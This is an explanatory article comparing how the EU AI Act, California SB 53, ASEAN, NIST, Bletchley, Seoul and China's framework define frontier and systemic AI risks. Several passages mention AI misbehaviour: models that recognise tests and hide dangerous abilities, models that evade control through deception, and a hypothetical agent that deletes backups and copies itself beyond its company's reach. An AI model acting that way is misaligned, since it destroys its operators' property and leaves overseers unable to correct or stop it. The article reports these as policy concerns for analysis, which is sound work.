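# How AI policy defines frontier and systemic risks, and why they are hard to scope

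## The models and the policy documents in question

"Frontier risk" and "systemic risk" are terms in AI policy for severe or large-scale harms that governments connect with the most capable AI models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union used the word "frontier" in a joint declaration at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. EU legislators wrote "systemic risk" into the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) used both "frontier" and "systemic" in a guide on generative AI in January 2025, and California's legislators used "catastrophic risk" in September 2025. The terms overlap but do not cover exactly the same harms or models. The documents also differ in whom they place duties on, and some impose no duties.

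### From training to product

Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or computer code from patterns in its training data. It uses a model, usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. During training, the network processes a very large number of examples. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, so nobody writes the rules by hand. According to ASEAN's guide, the Vietnamese developer VinAI trained its language model PhoGPT on more than 102 billion words of Vietnamese text from sources such as Wikipedia, books, legal documents and news articles.

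After this initial training, developers refine the model for particular tasks and for safety, a stage called post-training. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power on each answer, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped to prepare. A model can therefore become more capable after the first large training run has ended, which complicates any rule based on that run alone. Bengio and colleagues also put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so most use somebody else's model.

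They then offer the public a system. ASEAN describes a generative AI system as one or more foundation models plus the infrastructure, user interface, extra safety measures and application software around them. "Foundation model" is close in meaning to the EU's legal term "general-purpose AI model", a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Suppose a software company licenses a language model from a large developer, adds a chat window, a filter for abusive messages and a bank's own documents, and sells the result to the bank. The bank's chatbot is the system, and the model inside it may also be part of thousands of other products.

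EU law has a name for each party in this chain. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the company that develops the model and places it on the market is its provider, whether or not it charges money. The software company is a downstream provider, and the bank is a deployer because it uses the chatbot under its own authority. Each party's duties depend on its role. Responsibility for a harm can be hard to assign because the developer may never learn what the bank uses the model for, and the bank cannot inspect how the developer trained it.

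The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for systems, based on their use and ranging from minimal to unacceptable. A tool that sorts job applications is high-risk because of how employers use it. An application that produces non-consensual sexual images falls under a ban that takes effect in December 2026. Systemic risk belongs to the rules on models and concerns what the most advanced models can do, wherever they are used. The two sets of rules can apply to one product. If a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, the high-risk duties apply as well, as *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms.

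### Compute, weights and tests

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Legislators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. "Compute" can also mean the chips themselves or the number of calculations they perform each second, but training thresholds are based on the total number of operations.

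An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. This helps researchers and companies with little money. But Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall the model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that there may be nobody monitoring what they do with it. A duty that depends on the developer's continuing control over a model has little effect once the weights are public.

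Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers may give it a standard set of problems (a benchmark) or try to provoke unsafe behaviour (red teaming). Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A policy definition based on capabilities can therefore be no more precise than the tests that measure them.

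### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

Many disputes over frontier risk come from using the word "risk" for four different things. A hazard is something that can cause harm. Exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach people or property. Harm is the actual injury or loss. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is the only one of the four terms in the AI Act's list of definitions.

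A gas cylinder in a ground-floor kitchen illustrates the difference between hazard, exposure, harm and risk. The gas is the hazard, and a larger cylinder is a greater one. Everyone close enough to be hurt by an explosion is exposed, including the family upstairs who cook on an electric stove. The burns and the wrecked kitchen would be the harm. Stating the risk requires knowing how likely an explosion is and how bad it would be. Ten years without a fire in the building is a record of harm. It gives some evidence about probability, though rather little if a tenant brought in a much larger cylinder last week.

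In AI, a model's dangerous capability is likewise a hazard. Exposure depends on whom its misuse or failure can affect, which may include people who don't use it. False medical advice from a chatbot mainly endangers the people who ask for it and perhaps those in their care, but a cyberattack planned with a model's help can shut down a hospital whose patients and staff have never used one. Low use is therefore good evidence of low exposure for some harms but not others. This matters for ASEAN's remark that frontier and systemic risks are not widespread in its region.

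The AI Act's definition of risk as a "combination" of probability and severity is also hard to apply because it gives no formula for combining them. If the two are simply multiplied, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 deaths equals a certainty of five deaths. Many governments would still want to treat these cases differently, because only the first could overwhelm every hospital in a city. The probability of a frontier risk is also often unknown, so multiplying gives an exact answer based on a guess. People who agree on all the facts about a model may still rank its risks differently because they weigh rare disasters differently.

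### Four kinds of document and their legal force

The AI Act is a statute for the whole EU, so it binds the people it names and a public authority can enforce it. Its rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. They also apply to companies outside the EU that want to place a model on the EU market. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026.

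The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", those who have trained or begun to train a model above the state's compute threshold. It places no duties on businesses that only use such a model. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise the results of their assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

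SB 53 is chiefly a disclosure law. It lets a large developer decide most of what goes into its published framework, including the thresholds for dangerous capability, but the developer must then follow that framework. If it doesn't, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code that providers can sign and follow to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it by other means, probably with more paperwork. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI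 signed only the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which concerns the few providers whose models carry systemic risk and expressly excludes AI systems.

In the UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participating countries "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for potentially harmful capabilities. They say developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but they set no penalty for neglecting it. Three ASEAN members, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, took part, so they had acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" more than a year before the regional guide appeared. The declaration also leaves each country free to classify risks according to its national circumstances.

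ASEAN's guide has the least legal force of the documents here, and companies can ignore it without breaking any rule. Unlike the statutes, it is addressed to policymakers in the region. It supplements a 2024 general guide on AI and offers recommendations for policymakers "to consider". These recommendations are for joint regional action and do not tell national governments what to enact. The guide might still influence national laws, since officials drafting them may well start with its definitions.

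| Document | Date | Legal force | Addressee | Term for severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Political commitment without penalties | Participating governments; developers by encouragement | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; rules on general-purpose models apply from August 2025 | Statute | For general-purpose models, their providers | Systemic risk |
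| ASEAN guide on generative AI | January 2025 | Non-binding guidance | ASEAN policymakers | Frontier risks and systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that sign | Systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in effect January 2026 | State statute | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Catastrophic risk |

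A definition needs to be more precise when it has legal force. If a statute is vague, a company cannot tell whether it owes a duty, and a court may eventually have to decide. Vagueness in a guide causes no such immediate problem and can even help ten or more governments agree on a text. The problem arises later, when an official tries to turn the guide into a rule and finds that "highly advanced" models could mean five models or fifty.

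Every policy document on these risks has to specify which harms and models it covers and who must act. These choices constrain one another. If the harms include job losses across an economy, a duty on a few model developers will not be enough, because no single developer controls employment. If they include the theft of a model's weights, a duty on a bank that uses the model in a chatbot is useless, because the bank has never held the weights. And if a rule covers only models above a certain amount of training compute, policymakers must explain why it excludes a smaller model with the same dangerous ability.

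## How policy documents separate present harms from frontier and systemic risks

Governments that write rules or guidance on generative AI usually separate harms that already occur from those they expect from more advanced models. ASEAN's guide has a list for each, but some harms appear on both. It also puts energy use on the future list, although data centres already use energy. Such overlaps arise because present harms can differ from frontier and systemic risks in at least five ways, so the same harm may count as "present" by one measure and "future" by another.

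### ASEAN's two lists

The ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance led the work on the guide, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page by Singapore's media and technology regulator. Section 2.1 covers "new or enhanced" risks. New risks are those that people do not typically associate with older, predictive AI. Enhanced risks existed already, but generative AI may change their effects or remedies. The section contains six risks, all of which come from ASEAN (2024), the region's earlier general guide on AI:

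- Mistakes and anthropomorphism: systems make persuasive errors, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. (Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to a machine.)
- Factually inaccurate responses and disinformation: systems amplify false claims and erode trust in reliable sources.
- Deepfakes, impersonation, fraudulent and malicious activities: realistic fake content makes identity theft and deception harder to prevent.
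- Infringement of intellectual property rights: developers may train on copyrighted works without a legal basis, or outputs may resemble existing works too closely.
- Privacy and confidentiality: models may reproduce personal data from their training, and employees may type confidential data into them.
- Propagation of embedded biases: outputs repeat stereotypes from the training data.

In Section 2.2, "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", the drafters describe the first six risks as "present-term risks with well-documented occurrence and mitigations". They contrast these with "potential long-term impacts", which they call frontier risks and which concern the use, controllability and value alignment of highly advanced systems. The risks from use include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also larger and more sophisticated scams, and deepfake pornography made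 without the subject's consent. Controllability concerns whether AI could escape human constraint. The drafters reported broad consensus in January 2025 that AI at the time could not, and disagreement over whether and when it might. If value alignment failed, self-improving systems would pursue goals in ways that harm people.

The same section lists "long-term systemic risks" from the wide development and adoption of generative AI, including labour market effects, privacy risks and environmental damage. It gives the most detail on the environment, where growing use of computing power could further increase carbon dioxide emissions and water consumption. Each list fills one page, but the guide's stated aim is to help policymakers address the six present risks, and it only "explores" the others.

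### Five possible dividing lines

Harms can be separated by whether they have already happened. The guide's terms "present-term" and "long-term" suggest this distinction, but the guide does not state how many cases make a harm present. "Long-term" can also mean either that a harm will start late or that it builds up slowly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary profile on generative AI, uses time scale in the second sense when it contrasts the immediate distress that a harmful deepfake can cause with the long-term effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions. A slow harm like the loss of trust may have begun years ago.

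Experts do not all expect frontier risks to arrive late. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 risks, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, while 22.1% chose disinformation and influence and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, so the experts agreed to some extent, but no risk came near a majority. Their main worries for the same five years therefore included risks from both of ASEAN's lists.

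Quality of evidence concerns how well people know a harm's frequency, size and causes. A common harm can still be poorly measured, especially when victims keep quiet. ASEAN's phrase "well-documented occurrence and mitigations" adds the condition that somebody has documented a remedy. Taken literally, this would remove a harm from the list of present harms if nobody knew how to stop it. A documented remedy may also work badly. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%.

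Severity is the size of the harm, which can be measured per event or across everyone harmed over time. An attack with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people in one event. A sexual deepfake gravely harms one person at a time, and the total harm grows with the number of victims. A policymaker who looks only at the worst single event will rank the weapon far higher, while one who also counts the people harmed each year may give deepfakes more weight than the label "ordinary" harm suggests.

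Dependence on advanced capability is closest to the literal meaning of "frontier". A harm does not depend on advanced capability if it would continue much as before with only older or smaller models available. Which harms depend on it can change over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Bengio and colleagues calculate that, at the upper end of current estimates, a model in 2030 could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute. A danger first limited to a few expensive models could therefore spread to many cheaper ones.

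Policy documents use breadth of effect to separate harm to particular people from harm to a whole market, society or ecosystem. NIST gives the example of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model for decisions such as hiring or lending. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's model can apply elsewhere, but if every employer in her city uses that model, she may get no interview at all, and each firm will see only its own rejection.

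The table applies these five lines to six cases. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Time of arrival | Evidence | Severity | Needs a frontier model? | Breadth | ASEAN's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | Happening | Known failure, uncertain total harm | Can be grave for a patient | No | Mostly individuals | Present |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Happening | Many cases, few reliable totals | From small sums to millions | No | Individuals and firms | Both |
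| Sexual deepfakes | Happening | Cases and surveys, uncertain prevalence | Grave for the victim | No | Individuals, mostly women and girls | Both |
| Loss of privacy | Happening | Known leaks, uncertain cumulative effect | Varies widely | No | From one person to a population | Both |
| Energy use | Happening | Measurable use, disputed environmental impact | Cumulative | Partly | Society and environment | Future |
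| Help with biological weapons | No known attack | Tests and expert judgement | Possibly mass deaths | Probably | Possibly whole populations | Future |

None of the five dividing lines reproduces ASEAN's division. Sorting risks by when they arrive would move energy use to the present list. Sorting them by whether they depend on advanced capability would keep biological weapons on the future list but take sexual deepfakes off it. Sorting them by breadth would keep energy use and labour-market effects together but separate them from a scam against one pensioner. Biological weapons fit the future list best because nearly every line puts them there.

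### Scams, sexual deepfakes, privacy and energy use

Scammers already use cloned voices to impersonate executives and relatives. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions, and a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Many of the tools are free or cheap and need no technical skill. However, ASEAN's entry on the future list concerns an increase in the "scale and sophistication" of scams. One could therefore read the present list as covering current fraud, and the future list as covering what better models would add, such as a system that holds thousands of convincing telephone conversations at once.

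That reading is sensible, but an official who adopted it would need to know how much AI-enabled fraud there is today to notice an increase and tell when the future risk had arrived. Figures on current fraud are scarce, partly because people and companies are too embarrassed to report being deceived.

The same reading helps less with sexual deepfakes. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. At that rate, a country of 50 million adults would have 1.1 million victims. The 2.2% is self-reported and may be too high or too low. According to NIST, the websites and apps that make such images had grown from niche forums into automated online businesses by 2024. Victims may suffer worse mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts.

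More capable models might make these images more realistic, but much of the harm does not depend on greater realism. Sexual images of children are harmful even when everyone can tell that they are artificial, and investigating them may take time needed to find real victims. ASEAN's guidance is inconsistent because it lists deepfakes as a present risk that officials should act on, but lists these images as a future risk. That would let officials postpone action on the kind of deepfake that does some of the worst damage.

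"Privacy" refers to somewhat different problems on the two lists. On the present list, ASEAN describes a model that reproduces personal data or an employee who discloses a client's secrets. The future list only mentions "privacy risks" as one effect of widespread adoption. These could include a problem NIST describes, in which a model combines scattered pieces of information to infer something sensitive that was neither in its training data nor disclosed by the user. If insurers, landlords and employers all started to use such inferences, a woman who had never told anyone about her illness could lose a flat because a model had guessed it from her shopping, and she could lose it even if the guess were wrong. The harm would be broader than that of a single leak, but it would not be confined to the future, since models can already make such inferences.

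Energy use is the clearest mismatch because models have used energy since the first training run. NIST cites an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York, but states that there is no agreed method for estimating the environmental impact of generative AI. Electricity use is easier to measure, although a data centre may also run many other programs. Bengio and colleagues cite a projection that AI computation worldwide would need about as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026, and a survey of experts whose median forecast was 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

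ASEAN's label makes sense if "long-term" means that the damage accumulates, but the best time for governments to act on a slow harm may come well before its worst effects. A data centre and the power plant that supplies it will probably run for many years, so a decision to build them now determines part of the later emissions.

### Other ways to sort the risks

NIST avoids listing any risk twice by putting all 12 in one list. They are access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; confabulation (false statements presented with confidence); dangerous or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias and homogenisation; unhealthy relations between people and systems, such as over-reliance; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and untraceable components from other suppliers. The list is alphabetical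 by full title, so weapons come first only because their entry begins with "CBRN".

NIST's profile covers only risks with an existing empirical basis and leaves out "speculative risks" of more advanced future systems. It therefore has no entry for loss of control or misalignment, which ASEAN puts on its future list. It does have an entry for weapons, although NIST says that danger may arise "in the future" and cites research that found language models gave little more help than a search engine. So NIST's criterion is whether researchers have studied a risk, even if their results are reassuring. This is reasonable, since others can repeat the same tests on the next model, but it also means that a serious danger can be left out because nobody has found a way to test for it.

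In its draft, NIST asked readers whether to group the 12 risks into technical faults, human misuse and effects on society. The final version keeps the single list and offers the grouping in a footnote. Data privacy appears in all three groups, which may be why NIST made the grouping optional. However, the single list does not rank the risks, so a small company that sells a customer-service chatbot has to work out for itself that it should spend more time on false answers than on nuclear weapons risks.

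The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three categories by how the harm arises. Bengio and colleagues say these categories can overlap and do not cover every risk. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable answers and loss of control. Systemic risks arise from widespread use and affect labour markets and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

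All of these count as "emerging risks", which the report defines as risks "at the frontier" of general-purpose AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues add that some are already causing documented harm, so a frontier risk in this sense can also be a present one. The chapter on risks opens with scams and sexual deepfakes, and it also covers fabricated answers. To concentrate on the frontier, the report leaves out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. These omissions include three of ASEAN's six present risks and the systemic risk that ASEAN's guide covers in most detail. The report still includes the electricity figures, but in a discussion of whether power shortages will slow AI progress.

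This history may explain why ASEAN's lists overlap. The guide's appendix cites a 2024 interim version of the international report as a source. NIST derived its footnote on malfunction, misuse and societal effects partly from the same work. ASEAN's second list divides risks in much the same way, into use, control and alignment, and systemic effects. The drafters probably kept their six risks from 2024 and then added a summary of a scheme meant to cover present and future risks together. That would explain why scams, sexual deepfakes and privacy appear in both lists.

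Sorting risks by mechanism helps in choosing a remedy. A developer can refuse dangerous requests to limit misuse and test for errors to limit malfunctions, but neither step helps a translator whose clients have all switched to AI. The categories are less useful when causes combine. If an attacker tricks a hospital's chatbot into revealing patient records, the attacker has misused it and the chatbot has also malfunctioned. The categories also don't show which harms are already occurring, because each contains both current harms and uncertain ones.

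The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with Chinese and foreign contributors, groups frontier AI risks into five areas and considers their timing separately. It describes crime, false information and failures of critical systems as harms that have already occurred to a considerable extent, and effects on employment and education as still accumulating. It calls for assessing catastrophic risks in advance because people don't yet understand what could trigger them. The report bases its recommended responses on how fast a harm spreads and whether it can be reversed. It recommends prompt containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, monitoring and early adjustment for slow ones, and tests and capability thresholds before a model's release for irreversible ones.

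This approach handles ASEAN's hard cases better than two lists do. It would require quick removal of sexual deepfakes, monitoring of energy use, and advance testing for biological weapons risks. All three measures could start this year. A government would still have to decide how much to spend on each, since speed and reversibility do not determine that.

### The distraction objection

Some critics think that frontier risks should receive much less attention, or none for now. They mainly criticize the focus on existential risk, a narrower category that covers threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In a comment at Oxford, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) wrote that the harms experts had warned about for years were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future", and urged people to focus on today's problems.

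Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that doomsday talk does damage in two ways. The image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. Doomsday talk also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports a similar complaint from academic ethicists, who blame industry leaders and the journalists who give them a platform.

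*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responds to a statement by leading AI scientists and company heads that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It questions whether people who give such warnings act as if they believe them, and argues that company heads who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. The argument has some force against anyone who claims the danger is immediate, but less against someone who sees a small or distant chance of disaster and wants governments to prepare.

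These critics fear losing public concern, money, legislators' time, and influence for people outside the industry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the objection depends on causal claims, for example that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then reduces work on present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry. The paper does accept that executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

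Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, object that Nature failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. Governments lose some money and time if they prepare for a disaster that never comes, but the loss could be enormous if they ignore one that does. This is a good reason not to dismiss a risk merely because it is uncertain. It does not show how much to spend on that risk, though, and delay in addressing present harms also hurts people who are already victims.

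### Testing whether attention shifts

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the objection. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

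Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If existential warnings distract people from immediate harms, people who read the warnings should rate those harms lower. The table shows the average change. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

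| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 (rounded) |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

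Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the objection's prediction, though only one of those six is statistically clear. The exception is a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and was not reproduced in the larger third study. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on the five-point scale. Participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

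The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but they cannot settle the dispute over policy. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas a ministry with ten AI specialists has to divide them between the two. The participants were also members of the public responding soon after reading a few headlines, while critics worry about years of influence on governments and funders. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, and the results support little more than that. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates them by citing them as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

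*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues on a "visibility gap", where the dominant priorities in AI governance can obscure already documented harms, from political to environmental ones. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and laws before and after governments took up frontier risks. They would also have to estimate what those governments would have done otherwise, since a ministry that drops a project on deepfakes might not have spent the money on present harms anyway.

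How much the two kinds of work compete also depends on what each requires. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that fixing current problems could help prevent extreme ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes another connection, in which social and political harms from existing AI make other threats to humanity worse. For instance, a society that no longer trusts its public institutions may cope badly with a pandemic, whatever caused the outbreak. An office that collects reports of AI incidents can record both a voice-clone fraud and an attempted cyberattack on a power grid. But a hotline for victims of sexual deepfakes needs counsellors and lawyers, while a test for help with biological weapons needs biologists. A small government may have to choose which to pay for first.

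## What policy documents mean by frontier risk

Frontier risks arise from the abilities of the most advanced AI models, so their scope depends on which models count as advanced. The two main kinds of definition are relative and absolute. A relative definition covers models near the top of the field. An absolute definition covers any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A model can meet one definition without meeting the other, and several policy documents combine the two.

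### The 2023 proposal

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than the policy debate. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) dates its use for the models behind chatbots to 2018. The blog Making Science Public (2023) reports that a search for the phrase in Scopus, a database of academic articles, found only nine results. The earliest was a 2019 article by Chinese researchers on the ethics of "frontier AI" in medicine. There, the phrase seems to have meant little more than "cutting-edge".

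Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave it a narrower meaning. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. They define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could" have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They give four examples of such abilities:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
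- producing and spreading highly persuasive, personalised disinformation with little instruction
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented and possibly catastrophic power
- evading human control through deception

This definition is absolute, but the word "could" makes it cover much more than models known to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. A rule that applied only after someone had demonstrated such an ability might take effect when the model was already in public use.

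Nobody can reliably say in advance which models "could" be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with models that advance the state of the art, and identifying them at first by very large training compute, much as California's SB 53 later did. Their definition describes harm in absolute terms, but regulators would apply it partly by comparing models with one another.

The two approaches already led to different classifications in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, was the leading model, so it was a frontier model in the relative sense. But Anderljung and colleagues wrote that models then in use did not appear to have sufficiently dangerous abilities, although they advised regulators to assume that the next generation could have them.

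"Frontier AI Regulation" describes frontier AI as a "dynamic category". A model might leave the category because society has built better defences, while more efficient training might bring smaller models into it. The paper concedes that its definition is too imprecise for binding regulation and considers several replacements. One would exempt any model expected to perform worse than a model already shown to be safe. Regulators could then learn from experience, but the comparison is hard to make because a new model trained with less computing power might still have a better algorithm or dataset, and so an ability that the older model lacked.

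### Bletchley and Seoul

Four months later, the governments at Bletchley defined the frontier relative to existing models. The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK Government, includes highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrow ones, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can qualify without any particular dangerous ability.

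"Today's" can mean 1 November 2023, in which case officials would compare every future model with GPT-4 and its rivals. It could also mean the day somebody applies the definition, and the standard would then rise with each new leading model. A statute would have to specify which meaning applies.

The declaration names "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". These phrases cover three problems that can occur separately: misuse, loss of control (people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model) and misalignment (a model pursues something other than what people intended).

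Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce its computing costs, and the agent deletes the company's only backups. The agent is misaligned because nobody wanted the backups deleted, but the company can still switch it off. If the agent has also copied itself to computers the company cannot reach, the company has lost control of it. If instead a dishonest employee told the agent to delete the backups and it obeyed, that would be misuse without misalignment.

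At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to the voluntary promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), "frontier AI" at the summit meant general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed "the most advanced AI models". This definition no longer includes the word "today's", which suggests that the standard moves as the field advances.

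The companies also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta fulfilled that promise with a later framework, in which it accepts that some models may be too dangerous to release. The Seoul commitments thus combine a relative definition, which selects the models to assess, with absolute thresholds, which determine when a company must act.

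The Commitments mention misuse but do not name loss of control or misalignment. Ministers at the same summit were more specific. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI that helps people build biological or chemical weapons. The ministers' statement also covers models that evade human oversight.

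Thresholds make a definition absolute only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Two companies could therefore get the same result from the same test of the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. For loss of control, most frameworks described open research questions instead of safeguards.

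### China's framework

The main publisher of China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, was TC260, a national standards committee under the country's internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the framework. It is not binding, but they expect China to turn it into binding technical standards much faster than the United States would turn NIST's comparable guidance into rules.

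TC260 organised the framework by kind of risk and did not single out the most capable models. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the framework separates flaws inherent in the technology, risks from its application, and "derivative" effects on society and the environment. It also sets out five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's level of intelligence, the setting it is used in and the scale of use. A fairly modest model that helped to run a power grid could therefore receive a high grade, although it would be far from the frontier under the Bletchley definition.

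The framework explicitly covers both misuse and loss of control. It warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it recommends excluding sensitive material on these subjects from training data. It also describes a future in which an AI system acquires outside resources, copies itself and seeks power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Its countermeasures include circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. It addresses misalignment less directly, through "value alignment" in an appendix on trustworthy AI.

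"Loss of control" may also mean something slightly different in Chinese texts. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It derives two senses from ordinary usage: a thing fails to work according to set rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The first sense would include the agent that deleted the backups, even though the company could still switch it off. Countries could therefore agree on "loss of control" without realising that they disagree about whether it includes ordinary misbehaviour.

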